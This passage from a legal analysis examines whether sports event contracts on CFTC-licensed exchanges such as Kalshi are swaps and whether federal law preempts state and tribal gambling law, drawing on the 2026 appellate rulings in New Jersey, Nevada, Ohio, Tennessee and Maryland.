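Kalshi's position conceded less than it may seem to. As the CFTC reads the Special Rule, the agency may ban gaming contracts but doesn't have to, so Kalshi could consistently hold that the agency had the power to ban sports contracts and that exchanges could sell them until it did. Kalshi's argument that Congress did not want sports betting on these exchanges is harder to reconcile with what the company did next.

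### The first sports contracts

Nadex, which now does business as Crypto.com, listed sports contracts in December 2024. In January 2025 the CFTC opened a review of two kinds. One paid based on which team won certain professional and college championships, and the other based on which hometown held a celebration for a title winner on a given date. The CFTC asked the exchange to suspend trading, but it refused. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency never acted to bar the contracts.

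Kalshi followed in January 2025, and its customers could soon trade on which teams would advance in the college basketball tournaments and who would win the U.S. Open golf championship. That same month, its lawyers told the appeals court that a football game is a game. The CFTC did not open a review, a point Kalshi emphasized in its October 2025 brief to the Fourth Circuit.

By the spring of 2025 sports contracts were on sale nationwide, although no federal official had found them lawful. The CFTC's silence still gave them a kind of presumptive federal status. Kalshi had already called event contracts "presumptively permissible" in its 2023 complaint. It could now add that it held a federal license, that it had certified the contracts as the law required, and that the only agency with power to ban them under the Special Rule had let them trade. A state that objected had to act against a product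 already trading on a federally licensed exchange.

The presumption is weaker than it looks because certification is only the exchange's own opinion of its product. If a contract on a game is not a swap or another instrument that the CEA covers, certifying it does not make it one, and the CFTC does not decide the question by taking no action on the filing. The CFTC's staff seems to have seen the risk. In September 2025 it sent exchanges and brokers a letter telling them to prepare for state enforcement over sports contracts and to disclose the danger to customers. Dechert reports that the agency had withdrawn the letter by March 2026.

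### The case for self-certification and the case against it

The argument for self-certification predates the procedure. In 1976 a committee that advised the CFTC warned that requiring exchanges to prove a contract's economic purpose would hamper innovation. The committee thought that a useful contract could bring large benefits and that a useless one would generally attract no traders. In 1982 an official of the Minneapolis Grain Exchange told Congress that getting approval was "very costly and time consuming."

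The CFTC adds that it never rejected a futures contract for lack of an economic purpose while it applied the test, from 1974 to 2000. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because exchanges had little reason to submit contracts they expected to fail. The old procedure also allowed new kinds of contracts, such as those on insured losses and the weather, which passed it in the 1990s.

The speed of listing matters more now because exchanges list so many more contracts. By the Congressional Research Service's count, they listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020, 131 in 2021 and about 1,600 in 2025, or more than six every business day in 2025. Many event contracts are also short-lived. If the CFTC took 90 days to approve a contract on next month's inflation figure, the figure would be published before trading could begin.

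The main objection is that the exchange judges its own product and earns money when people trade it. Mistakes then reach the public before anyone corrects them. The CFTC concedes that contracts that harm the public interest may trade while it reviews them, and that it would have to close out customers' positions if it then banned them. It calls this inevitable under the statute. The committee's view that a bad contract simply goes untraded also doesn't fit gambling well, because a contract with no commercial use can attract a very large number of traders.

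Self-certification also lets commissioners who favor a product allow it by doing nothing. Exchanges once needed the CFTC's approval before listing a contract, but now a contract stays on the market until the CFTC acts, so the commissioners need not vote or give a written reason that anyone could challenge in court. In March 2021 the CFTC's staff was ready to ban football contracts that only businesses connected with the games could buy. Less than four years later, exchanges were selling sports contracts to the general public, although neither Congress nor the CFTC had changed the Special Rule or Rule 40.11 in the meantime.

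## Whether a sports contract is a swap

If a sports contract is not a swap, Kalshi's certification cannot make it one, and the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction over swaps does not shield it from state gambling law. Four federal appeals courts ruled on Kalshi's dispute with the states in 2026:

| Court | Date | State | Vote | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit | April 6, 2026 | New Jersey | 2–1 | Kalshi |
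| Ninth Circuit | August 28, 2026 | Nevada | 3–0 | Nevada |
| Sixth Circuit | September 25, 2026 | Ohio and Tennessee | 3–0 | Ohio and Tennessee |
| Fourth Circuit | November 17, 2026 | Maryland | 2–1 | Maryland |

All four rulings concern preliminary injunctions, temporary orders that a court makes before trial, partly on the basis of who is likely to win, so none of them ends a case. Porter, writing for the Third Circuit, asked whether Kalshi had a "reasonable chance" of winning, which can be less than an even chance, while Nelson and Lee asked whether it was likely to win. The difference in standards probably did not matter much, since Porter wrote without qualification that the contracts are swaps.

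The Fourth Circuit's ruling is the hardest to classify. *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the two judges who sided with Maryland did so for different reasons, so the vote alone does not commit the court to a definition of a swap. After the oral argument in May, O'Boyle (2026), in *Fourth Circuit Judges Wary Of Kalshi's Sports Contracts*, thought the judges might find that Kalshi complied with the letter of the law but not its spirit. Kalshi told Raymond that the decision showed its opponents have "no unified coherent legal argument." That is a fair point about their reasoning, but two votes were enough for Maryland to win.

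Kalshi also argued that the Ninth Circuit should not decide what a swap is, because Nevada was in effect challenging a CFTC decision and should have sued the agency. Nelson and Lee replied that there was no decision to challenge, since Kalshi had certified the contracts itself. Even the CFTC's brief in the case suggested that the court could interpret the definition. Porter gave the listings more weight. He wrote that the CFTC had "already certified" many sports contracts, although the exchange certifies them.

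### The Third Circuit's reading

The event prong of the definition covers a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." Porter reasoned that the result of a game meets this description because it affects people outside the contract. The trial judge had listed sponsors, advertisers, television networks, the teams, and local and national communities. For example, a team that keeps winning sells more tickets, and its broadcaster can charge more for advertising.

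Porter thought "the analysis need not go further." He did not ask how large the consequence must be, or whether one ordinary game has any that a sponsor or city would notice. He also reviewed the trial judge's list only for clear error, the lenient standard that appeals courts apply to findings of fact.

New Jersey proposed a stricter test, under which the event must be "joined or connected" with a financial, economic or commercial instrument or measure. A contract on next month's inflation rate would pass, because inflation is an economic measure, but a contract on a touchdown would fail. Porter rejected the test because it demands more than Congress did. He seems right, since Congress wrote "consequence," not "instrument or measure." A hurricane has obvious economic consequences, but it is neither an instrument nor a measure.

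The history of the definition gives Porter's reading some support. *Federal Preemption in Sports Prediction Market Litigation*, an article from the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that Congress named weather and emissions swaps, which had caused no alarm, as well as the credit default swaps that had done the most damage in 2008. The article infers that Congress wanted a definition without gaps.

The CFTC now agrees with Kalshi and has argued in a brief to the Sixth Circuit that sports contracts on licensed exchanges are swaps, according to Lofchie's *CFTC Argues for Federal Preemption of State Gambling Law*. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC when Dodd-Frank became law, filed a brief in the same case arguing that they are not swaps, as The Defiant reports in *Gensler Files Brief Arguing Sports Prediction Markets Fall Outside CFTC Swap Rules*.

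Judge Roth, who dissented in the Third Circuit, conceded that on a plain reading sports contracts "fit comfortably within the statutory definition," and Porter quoted the concession against her. But she thought courts should not read a statute literally when the result defeats its purpose or "defies rationality," and she feared that Kalshi's reading would lead to such a result. She found both sides' arguments compelling and left open whether the contracts are swaps, because she would have ruled for New Jersey even if they were. All three judges therefore accepted that the plain words favor Kalshi, and none held that the contracts fall outside the definition.

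### The occurrence of a game and its outcome

Judge Andrew Gordon of the federal trial court in Nevada distinguished an event's occurrence from its outcome, a distinction the Third Circuit did not discuss. He had granted Kalshi an injunction in April 2025, but he refused one to Crypto.com on October 14, 2025, and withdrew Kalshi's later that year for the same reasons, as Nelson and Lee recount. The event prong covers payments that depend on the "occurrence, nonoccurrence, or the extent of the occurrence" of an event. Gordon reasoned that the Super Bowl is an event and that whether it takes place concerns its occurrence, but that which team wins concerns its outcome, which the definition does not mention.

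On this reading, a contract that pays if a storm cancels the game would be a swap, and a hotel near the stadium might well want one. A contract that pays if the visiting team wins would not be a swap, no matter how much the hotel's guests spend after the win.

Kalshi replied by citing dictionaries, some of which define an event as any "thing that happens" and some as an outcome or result. Gordon thought the second meaning was archaic. Nelson and Lee agreed, and argued that in ordinary speech people do not call a Dodgers victory in the World Series or a quarterback's number of touchdowns an "event." They also thought "event" and "occurrence" must mean different things, since Congress used both words in one phrase. Kalshi's own filings with the CFTC weakened its argument by describing the contracts as based on the "outcome" of a recurrent event.

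The distinction has several weaknesses:

- **"Occurrence" and "event" already differ on Kalshi's reading.** The event is the thing that happens, such as a victory, and its occurrence is the fact that it happens. Neither word is superfluous.
- **The definition also covers a "contingency."** Kalshi cited a dictionary that defines the word as something liable to happen as an adjunct to, or result of, something else. A victory is the result of a game. The Ninth Circuit quoted the definition but did not explain why a victory is not a contingency.
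- **Other contracts also depend on outcomes.** An election is an event, and one could call the winner its outcome. If so, Gordon's distinction would exclude the contracts on control of Congress that Kalshi fought the CFTC to list. The Ninth Circuit sent Nevada's challenge to Kalshi's election contracts back to Gordon, who had not yet considered whether they are swaps.

A defender of the distinction could say that people speak of an election result as an event in its own right, as they do of an interest rate cut. That may be true, but the distinction would then depend on how people talk about a result, not on whether the result is an event.

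### How close the consequence must be

Gordon also argued that "associated with" requires the event to be "inherently" connected with a potential economic consequence. A downstream effect, such as higher sales of a team's jerseys, would not count. Nelson and Lee adopted this reading. Kalshi had acknowledged that on its own theory practically everything has a potential economic consequence, and the court objected that the phrase would then exclude almost nothing.

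The panel also looked at the words around the event prong. Most of the definition concerns interest rates, currencies, securities and similar financial measures. Weather and emissions swaps do not fit that pattern, but the judges wrote that weather and emissions are unlike the winner of a game.

They did not explain the difference. The economic consequences of a cold January are also downstream, because households burn more fuel and that raises the price of gas. The dictionary definitions they cited ("connect," "join together," "connect in the mind") do not include the idea of an inherent link either. It is easier to defend the difference between a cold winter and a football score as one of size and directness. Weather reliably changes the costs of whole industries, while most games change very little for anyone who has not bet on them.

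Judge Lee took roughly that approach in a concurring opinion. He acknowledged that a New York Mets loss might have a marginal economic effect if fans drank more beer to console themselves. But he found it fanciful to associate one game in a 162-game season with the kind of consequence people expect in a swap contract. His argument is weaker for a contract on the World Series, and he accepted that "some unique sports events" might be part of a swap.

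Nevada also argued that swaps help businesses hedge, while Kalshi's contracts create new risk for ordinary consumers. This describes most sports trading well, but the event prong does not mention hedging. The next clause of the definition requires a contract to transfer financial risk from one party to the other. A court could infer that Congress expected every swap to transfer risk, or that it deliberately left the requirement out of the event prong.

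Kalshi had two other arguments available. It argued that its contracts were futures or options on an "excluded commodity," a category Congress created in 2000 for events with economic consequences. The Ninth Circuit doubted that the grant of exclusive jurisdiction covers that category. It also thought the contracts would not qualify anyway, because the 2000 definition requires an actual consequence, while the swap definition requires only a potential one. The swap definition also covers contracts "commonly known to the trade" as swaps. Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps?*, a commentary from a law firm that represented an exchange supporting Kalshi in the Third Circuit, notes that the Ninth Circuit did not consider this clause.

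### A bet can also be a swap

Nelson and Lee conceded that Kalshi's reading has some appeal if one considers the words "event" and "associated with" alone, but they rejected it because of gambling law. They imagined a customer who bets at Caesars that the Las Vegas Raiders will win by more than 7.5 points, and who could buy a contract on the same outcome from Kalshi. Both transactions fit a legal dictionary's definition of a wager, and Kalshi had advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states."

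Congress had passed several laws on gambling, including one on tribal casinos and one on bets sent by wire. The judges did not believe that it had then moved sports betting to the CFTC by defining swaps in a law about Wall Street. They also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which a court expects Congress to speak clearly when giving an agency power over a matter of great economic and political importance. Americans bet almost $150 billion on sports in 2024, according to a brief from 39 states and the District of Columbia that the judges cited.

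A contract that is a bet may still be a swap. Credit default swaps closely resemble insurance, but Congress classified them as swaps. Kalshi also pointed to a federal internet gambling law that excludes trades on a DCM from its definition of a bet. The court answered that this law does not alter other statutes, so its definition does not control the ordinary meaning of a wager elsewhere.

The Special Rule is harder for the states to explain. It allows the CFTC to ban event contracts that involve gaming, and Congress would hardly have needed it if no gaming contract could qualify for trading on a DCM. Lee wrote that the provision gave him "pause" because it seems to let the CFTC permit some gaming contracts. He did not resolve the problem, but he thought that Rule 40.11 currently bars all of them. The CFTC rejects that reading and has proposed amending the rule to remove it.

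The Ninth Circuit concluded that sports contracts are "likely not swaps." In a short ruling the same day against Robinhood, a broker that offers event contracts, the Ninth Circuit (2026) wrote more bluntly that such contracts "are not 'swaps'" and cited its Kalshi opinion. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Ninth Circuit Rules in Favor of Nevada* (2026), a press release, notes that Crypto.com also lost.

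The Sixth Circuit reviewed two conflicting trial court rulings. In Ohio, Chief Judge Sarah Morrison had held that Kalshi failed to show that its contracts were swaps, while in Tennessee, Judge Aleta Trauger had held that they were. On March 10, 2026, the day after Morrison's ruling, a Michigan judge rejected the swap label in a case brought by Polymarket, according to Dechert. In the Sixth Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), Judge Julia Gibbons agreed with Morrison that Kalshi "has not shown" that its contracts meet the definition. She also held that even if they were swaps, the CEA would not preempt the states' gambling laws.

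The definition therefore matters more in Nevada than in Ohio and Tennessee. The Ninth Circuit accepted that states may not regulate swaps traded on a DCM, so Nevada's victory depends on sports contracts falling outside the definition. The Sixth Circuit's ruling gives Ohio and Tennessee a second ground, which Kalshi would still have to overturn to win there even if the Supreme Court adopted Porter's reading of the event prong.

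### Whether bingo and sportsbook bets would be illegal

The most serious objection to the broad reading comes from section 2(e) of the CEA, which lets only institutions and very wealthy investors enter into swaps outside a DCM.

Suppose a customer at a Las Vegas sportsbook places a $150 bet that pays out if a football team wins. If the team's victory is an event associated with a potential economic consequence, the bet meets the definition of a swap, as does a Kalshi contract on the same game. The bet would then be illegal under federal law, because the customer is not a wealthy investor and the sportsbook is not a DCM. Roth wrote that if courts took the definition to its logical extreme, anyone who gambled outside a DCM would commit a felony. She applied the definition to charity raffles, casino games and a neighborhood ping-pong match.

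Porter dismissed these examples as "inference upon inference," writing that Kalshi had not claimed, and the trial court had not held, that the CFTC regulates bingo or ping-pong. In Bloomberg Government's *Kalshi Stays Free of New Jersey Regs With Appeals Court Win*, the lawyer Aitan Goelman replied that such regulation is a "natural and inevitable consequence" of Kalshi's logic, whether or not Kalshi asks for it.

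Goelman has the better argument. Kalshi asked the court to protect only trading on its own exchange, but a definition that covers a contract at Kalshi must also cover the same contract at Caesars, because the event prong does not refer to where people make a contract. Section 2(e) would also be pointless if a contract had to be on an exchange to be a swap.

Some of Roth's examples are weaker than others. She counted the ping-pong match because one of the bettors would make money on it. If the bettors' own winnings do not count, a neighborhood match or a church bingo game probably has no economic consequence, so a bet on it is not a swap. Porter's reading can easily exclude those bets, since he relied on consequences for sponsors, broadcasters and cities. But it cannot exclude the sportsbook bet on a professional team, because the game affects the same sponsors and cities wherever the customer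 bets. Nelson and Lee added that ping-pong is a realistic example, since Kalshi offers contracts on professional table tennis.

The remaining bets make up most of the legal sports betting business. Nevada's sportsbooks were operating openly when Congress passed Dodd-Frank in 2010, and the Ninth Circuit observed that for more than a decade nobody suggested the law had made the CFTC a national gambling regulator. Congress is unlikely to have outlawed those sportsbooks' ordinary business without mentioning it. This is good evidence that the broadest reading is wrong, though it does not show which narrower reading is correct.

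### The power to "further define" a swap

Porter also answered that the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission could deal with far-fetched cases by using their power under Dodd-Frank to "further define" the term "swap." The agencies did something similar in 2012, when they excluded certain consumer transactions, such as a household's agreement to buy heating fuel at a capped price, and products that have traditionally counted as insurance. A life insurance policy would otherwise come close to meeting the event prong, since it pays when a person dies and a death has financial consequences.

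These exclusions support Porter's view that Congress wrote the definition broadly and expected the agencies to narrow it. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes, but it also recognized that Congress sometimes expressly delegates the power to define a term. The phrase "further define" looks like such a delegation, and the CFTC has since taken up an exclusion for sportsbooks.

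Nelson and Lee replied that if sportsbook bets are legal only after the agencies exclude them, the definition Congress wrote must include them. The judges would not attribute that choice to Congress.

The agencies' power to define "swap" also fits awkwardly with the claim that the text is plain. If the event prong clearly covers a sportsbook bet, a court may doubt that agencies told to define the term "further" can exclude the bet. If they can, the text is less clear than Porter found it, and a judge could likewise exclude sports contracts on an exchange. Kalshi could answer that the agencies may distinguish a sportsbook from a supervised exchange for policy reasons, but that a judge interpreting a single definition may not.

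Even if an exclusion were valid, the broad reading would mean that customers of licensed sportsbooks were entering into illegal swaps from the time the Dodd-Frank rules took effect until the agencies excluded their bets. After that, their bets would be legal only as long as the agencies kept the exclusion in place.

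## Whether federal law displaces state gambling law

Even if a sports contract is a swap, a court must still decide whether Congress displaced state gambling law for swaps on a licensed exchange, and judges disagree about that too:

| Judge | Court | Are sports contracts swaps? | Does federal law displace state gambling law for swaps on a DCM? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porter | Third Circuit | Yes | Yes |
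| Roth, dissenting | Third Circuit | Left open | No |
| Nelson and Lee | Ninth Circuit | Probably not | Yes |
| Gibbons | Sixth Circuit | Kalshi has not shown that they are | No |
| Benjamin, dissenting | Fourth Circuit | Yes | Yes |

Kalshi can win only if the answer to both questions is yes. Roger Gregory and Stephanie Thacker, the Fourth Circuit judges who ruled for Maryland, both concluded that state gaming laws may still apply. Raymond reports that they did so on different grounds, so no single row describes both judges.

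### How to describe the field

Field preemption depends on how a court defines the field, and a single trade can fall within several. Someone who buys a contract on a football team is trading on a licensed exchange and is also, in everyday language, betting on sports. New Jersey described the field as sports gambling, which Congress has plainly not taken over. Kalshi described it as trading on DCMs, over which Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction.

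Porter chose Kalshi's description. He reasoned that the grant of jurisdiction covers transactions on a DCM, and that the provision preserving state statutes covers only off-exchange transactions. He also cited earlier appeals court decisions holding that the CEA displaces state laws regulating futures trading. In one, from 1992, farmers had sued the Chicago Board of Trade under state law over an emergency order that forced large traders to give up soybean futures. The Seventh Circuit held that federal law displaces state laws that "directly affect" trading on a futures exchange.

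A state ban on one of Kalshi's contracts affects trading. But none of the decisions Porter relied on for this point involved a gambling law, and no one in the farmers' case disputed that the soybean contracts were futures.

Judges usually protect the states by describing the federal field narrowly. Here the narrow description favored Kalshi because it covered only the exchange and left out gambling. Porter quoted a warning from an earlier Third Circuit case against describing a preempted field "too broadly," and Nelson and Lee quoted the same warning when they ruled for Nevada.

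Roth conceded that federal law occupies the field of trading on DCMs. But she argued that this is only a subfield of futures trading, and that occupying a subfield is not enough to displace state law in an area the states have traditionally controlled. In her view, courts find field preemption in broad subjects such as immigration and foreign affairs. She relied on a 2010 Third Circuit case about radio emissions from cell phones that found federal rules occupied only a limited subfield. The phone companies won that case anyway, because the lawsuit conflicted with the federal standards. Under Roth's approach, Kalshi could therefore still win, but it would have to prove an actual conflict.

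Federal law can also fully occupy a narrow field. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the federal government had taken over the regulation of nuclear safety, which is hardly a broader subject than derivatives trading. The Court still let California block new nuclear plants because the state's reasons were economic. The decision undercuts Roth's distinction between fields and subfields, but it also helps the states, since a state law whose aim differs from the federal law's can survive even if it stops the federally regulated activity.

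Nelson and Lee considered what the state laws target, citing a 2015 Supreme Court case about natural gas. In that case, customers sued pipeline companies under state antitrust law for manipulating prices. The companies argued that only federal regulators could police the wholesale gas market. The Court let the suits proceed because antitrust law applies to businesses in general and does not target wholesale gas sales. By the same reasoning, Nevada's laws target anyone who runs an unlicensed "sports pool," and Congress has left gambling to the states.

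The aim of the state law cannot be decisive, because Nevada could then ban weather swaps as well. Nevada's laws cover wagers on "sporting events or other events," and a payment that depends on next month's temperature is such a wager under the legal dictionary definition the judges used. Yet the judges wrote that federal law would stop a state from regulating a weather swap. The weather swap escapes state law only because it is a swap, so the outcome in the Ninth Circuit depends on the definition of a swap. Nelson and Lee acknowledged this when they wrote that they rejected Porter's conclusion about field preemption because they disagreed with him about whether the contracts are swaps.

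Porter's description also has a problem, because DCMs trade some products outside the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. In December 2025 the CFTC announced the first trading of spot cryptocurrency contracts, which are for immediate sale, on federally regulated exchanges. The grant of exclusive jurisdiction does not list spot contracts. Kalshi had argued that federal law supersedes state law for every transaction on a DCM, and Nelson and Lee used the spot contracts to show that it does not. The occupied field is at most the trading of swaps, futures and the other listed instruments on a DCM.

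### Whether "exclusive" excludes the states

Porter treated the preemption as implied, but Nelson and Lee held that the words "exclusive jurisdiction" expressly displace state regulation of swaps on a DCM. They acknowledged that the Supreme Court said in 1982 that Congress meant those words to separate the CFTC's functions from those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and other agencies. But they reasoned that an exclusive power excludes everyone else, including the states.

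They also relied on the first savings clause, which preserves the jurisdiction of state regulators "[e]xcept as hereinabove provided." They reasoned that Congress would not have needed this exception if the grant of exclusive jurisdiction took nothing away from the states. A state could reply that Congress needed the exception anyway, because the clause also preserves the jurisdiction of federal regulators.

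Because Nelson and Lee called the grant express, they also had a reason to set aside the presumption against preemption. Nevada would have lost without their narrow definition of a swap.

Chief Judge Sarah Morrison in Ohio read the clause in the opposite way, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed her ruling. She accepts that the CEA has some preemptive effect but concludes that it leaves "ample room" for states to regulate matters "tangential" to trading swaps and futures on DCMs. It is hard to decide what counts as tangential. A state tax on an exchange's office building would, but an order to stop selling a contract is much closer to the trading itself. Morrison's reading is easier to defend if Ohio is regulating the wager and the exchange is only where the customer places it.

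Roth argued from the savings clauses that Congress had not occupied the field at all. She reasoned that field preemption requires complete occupation, and she compared a field with enclaves of state authority to Swiss cheese. The exception in the first clause did not matter to her, because any savings clause showed that Congress had left room for state law. She thought Kalshi's position was even weaker under the next sentence of the statute, which preserves the jurisdiction of state courts without exception.

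Porter answered that the sentence about courts preserves only common-law claims, such as a customer's suit for fraud or negligence. Other appeals courts had allowed such claims while holding that federal law displaces state regulation of futures. He added that Congress lets states set stricter standards than federal ones in some statutes but did not do so here.

Roth's inference also depends on how one defines the field. If the field is all futures trading, the savings clauses create exceptions to federal control. If it is only the regulation of trading on licensed exchanges, common-law suits are the only exception, because most of the authority the clauses preserve lies outside the field. Roth had already agreed that federal law occupies this smaller field, so the savings clauses only weakly support her conclusion.

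### What to make of Congress's silence

Congress did not mention gambling when it gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction in 1974, or when it extended that jurisdiction to swaps in 2010. A brief filed against Kalshi in the Third Circuit in August 2025 ridiculed the idea that Congress had undone decades of gambling policy by adding "a single word." Gregory made a related point in the Fourth Circuit, writing that Congress "knows how to displace traditional state police powers when it chooses to," meaning a state's general authority to protect health, safety and morals.

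Gregory voted for Maryland, though he had seemed to lean the other way at the oral argument in May 2026. According to InGame, he said then that the swap definition was worded broadly because Congress "wanted it to be a field preemption." His vote shows that what judges say at argument doesn't always predict how they will rule.

The obvious example of Congress deliberately displacing gambling law is the provision that expressly overrides state gaming laws for certain off-exchange transactions. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets* explains that a federal trial judge in New York relied on this provision in rejecting Kalshi's arguments. Nelson and Lee found that reasoning unpersuasive because Congress does not need to use any "magic words."

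Kalshi's main reply is that Congress did address gambling on exchanges, in the Special Rule. Kalshi argues that if the CFTC may decide whether a gaming contract is contrary to the public interest, 50 states may not make the same decision for themselves. Nelson and Lee answered that if Kalshi certified a life insurance policy as an event contract, on the theory that a death has financial consequences, and the CFTC did nothing, nobody would conclude that states had lost the power to regulate that policy.

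The hypothetical is only partly apt. The 2012 exclusion of traditional insurance would make Kalshi's certification false, but as of December 2026 there is no such exclusion for sports bets. Still, it shows that a certification followed by federal inaction cannot displace state law by itself.

The states also draw support from the Special Rule, which lets the CFTC ban contracts involving activity that is unlawful under state law. Adam Abelson, the federal trial judge in Maryland, concluded from this that Congress meant some state laws to operate alongside the CEA, and Nelson and Lee quoted his conclusion with approval. The New York judge agreed.

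But the phrase may refer only to the event on which a contract pays, as Judge Cobb held in Kalshi's 2024 case against the CFTC. It would then cover a contract on the number of car thefts in Ohio, because car theft is a crime there, but would not affect whether Ohio may punish the trading. In its complaint against Tennessee, Kalshi (2026) also quoted the CFTC's statement on appeal in the 2024 case that "event contracts never violate state law when they are traded on a DCM," though a court need not defer to the agency.

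### How the presumption against preemption affects the result

Congress's failure to mention trading on DCMs can be interpreted in more than one way, so Roth applied the presumption and would have ruled for the state. She rejected the argument that a century of federal derivatives regulation makes the presumption irrelevant, because the Supreme Court had applied it to drug labels despite an equally long history of federal regulation.

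Porter replied that states have not traditionally regulated interstate gambling. He cited a 2025 case about online horse race betting in Michigan, in which the Sixth Circuit declined to apply the presumption for that reason. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio and Tennessee anyway.

Roth had a good reply to the claim that interstate gambling is a federal subject. Federal gambling laws, such as the Wire Act of 1961, generally support state policy and include provisions preserving state law. In a 1978 law on interstate horse race betting, Congress declared that states should have "primary responsibility" for deciding which gambling is legal within their borders. A later Congress could still give the CFTC authority over some bets, but after that declaration it would be less likely to do so without discussing the subject.

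Nelson and Lee relied instead on the major questions doctrine, which had a similar effect. The doctrine protects Congress's choices against agencies that claim too much power, whereas the presumption protects states against Congress. It fits this case somewhat awkwardly, because the CFTC's claim of authority would mostly free an exchange from state restrictions rather than impose new ones on gamblers.

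### Fifty sets of rules

The New Jersey trial judge had relied only on field preemption, but Porter held that conflict preemption also applied. He thought that Congress had created the CFTC to replace a patchwork of state rules with a single regulator, and that New Jersey's ban would bring the patchwork back. In its brief to the Fourth Circuit, Kalshi likewise faulted the Maryland trial judge for not addressing the effect of letting all 50 states make their own decisions about an exchange's contracts.

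The argument for preemption is strong for ordinary derivatives. If each state could treat grain futures as gambling, as Missouri once did, an Illinois farmer locking in a corn price would have fewer people to trade with, and the exchange's price would reflect fewer opinions about the harvest. Even Nelson and Lee accepted that a state may not regulate weather or interest rate swaps on a DCM.

The argument for uniform national rules is weaker for gambling, where Congress has accepted that state laws differ. Utah and Hawaii prohibit nearly all gambling, Nevada's economy depends heavily on it, and New Jersey allows sports betting except on certain college games. In the 1978 law, Congress also declared that the federal government should stop one state from interfering with another's gambling policies. A national sports market that Utah cannot keep out interferes with Utah's policy, even though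 the cause would be a federal license rather than another state. Sportsbooks also operate under different rules in nearly 40 states, which suggests that the variation is expensive but manageable.

Roth objected to the way Porter reasoned from a statute's purpose, quoting a 1987 Supreme Court decision that "no legislation pursues its purposes at all costs." She looked instead at the Special Rule, the CEA's only provision on gaming contracts, and at the CFTC's Rule 40.11. She read Rule 40.11 as already prohibiting contracts on games, so in her view a state that bans them supports federal policy. Nelson and Lee read the rule the same way.

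The CFTC's failure to enforce the rule did not change Roth's view, because an agency's inaction cannot displace state law. She cited a 2002 case in which a woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. The Coast Guard had considered requiring propeller guards but decided not to. The Supreme Court let her husband sue the engine maker under state law, since a decision not to regulate does not by itself bar states from acting.

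The comparison is imperfect, because the CFTC licenses Kalshi's exchange, while the Coast Guard did not license each engine. Roth's point about Rule 40.11 will no longer apply if the CFTC finalizes its proposed amendment. The argument from federal inaction would still apply unless the CFTC also adopted a rule that expressly allows sports contracts.

### Whether an exchange can obey both sets of rules

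Kalshi also claims that it cannot comply with both state and federal law. A CFTC rule requires a DCM to give traders "impartial access" to its markets. New Jersey requires the gaming it regulates to occur only within the state, and Maryland, according to Kalshi's brief, requires everyone who places a position to be in Maryland. A national exchange can match a buyer in Maryland with a seller anywhere, so Kalshi calls Maryland's requirement "flatly impossible."

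Kalshi could comply with a state's gambling law in two ways. It could get a license, but the in-state requirement might then force it to run a separate market for each state. Or it could stop selling sports contracts in the state by using geofencing, software that blocks trades based on a customer's location.

Roth thought separate markets were allowed. The CFTC wrote the access rule to stop exchanges from limiting membership to a favored few, for example by requiring a high net worth. The rule lets an exchange create categories of participants as long as it does not discriminate within a category. New Jersey's lawyer told the court that the company Sporttrade already offers event contracts in the state while complying with both sets of rules. A separate market would still be a worse product, since a trader in a small state might find nobody to take the other side of a trade.

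Nelson and Lee focused on geofencing, which Nevada's regulated companies already use. They found no explanation of why declining to sell sports contracts in one state would break the access rule, and no evidence that the CFTC would punish an exchange for obeying state law. They wrote that Kalshi could afford the software but was seeking an advantage over its competitors.

A 2013 Supreme Court decision gives Kalshi a possible answer that deserves more attention. A drugmaker could not meet a state's safety standard without changing its label, which federal law forbade. The lower court said the company could comply with both laws by not selling the drug. The Supreme Court rejected this because that reasoning would eliminate almost any conflict between state and federal law. Geofencing similarly avoids the conflict by ending sales in the state.

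A state can reply that the drugmaker had no lawful way to keep selling, while Kalshi could apply for a license. The answer would then depend on whether a separate in-state market satisfies the access rule, which is largely for the CFTC to decide.

Aleta Trauger in Tennessee was the only trial judge to rule for Kalshi on the ground that it could not obey both federal and state law, according to InGame. The Sixth Circuit vacated her injunction. But the evidence on whether exchanges can obey both may be changing. By November 2026 the CFTC was pushing its exchanges to ease geographic restrictions, as The Defiant's *Kalshi Loses Maryland Sports-Betting Appeal in Split Ruling* (2026) notes. If the agency required exchanges to serve every state, the Ninth Circuit's finding that obeying Nevada carries no federal risk would be out of date. A court would then have to decide whether the CFTC may create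 a conflict with state law by changing its access policy.

### Tribal gaming

Native American tribes have an argument that does not depend on preemption. The Indian Gaming Regulatory Act of 1988 governs gambling on tribal land and generally requires an agreement between the tribe and the state for casino games and sports betting. Some of these agreements give a tribe the exclusive right to offer certain games in return for a share of the revenue. A customer on a reservation who buys a sports contract from Kalshi bypasses both the tribe's regulators and its casino.

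The Supremacy Clause ranks federal law above state law, so it does not resolve a conflict between the gaming act and the CEA, which are both federal. Kalshi therefore has to show that the 2010 amendments partly repealed the gaming act, or that the act does not cover its contracts. Courts rarely find that Congress has repealed a law without saying so. A brief filed in the Fourth Circuit in December 2025 argued that Congress could not have intended to repeal the gaming act, because sports contracts do not meet the definition of a swap.

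Nelson and Lee mentioned tribes along with states as the traditional regulators of gambling, and wrote that Congress had not impliedly repealed its other gambling statutes. *Ninth Circuit Upholds State and Tribal Authority Over Sports-Related Event Contracts* (Meggesto, 2026) presented the ruling as a victory for tribes too. That may overstate it somewhat, since 24 tribes supported Nevada in a brief but no tribe was a party, and the court had no claim under the gaming act to decide.

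The ruling does help tribes indirectly. In November 2025 a federal judge in California ruled against the Blue Lake Rancheria, which had sued Kalshi, partly because the judge concluded that the CFTC, not the court, had to decide whether the contracts violated the CEA. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind that judge, has since held that courts may decide for themselves whether a contract is a swap.

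Even so, a tribe must persuade a court that the gambling happens on its land. Someone on a reservation may be trading with someone in Boston through an exchange based in New York. States face a similar problem when they claim authority over trades that cross their borders. The tribes' claim is weaker than the states' in one practical respect, because the 1988 act is limited to Indian lands and many of the tribes' casino customers live elsewhere.

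### The same contract in Newark and Las Vegas

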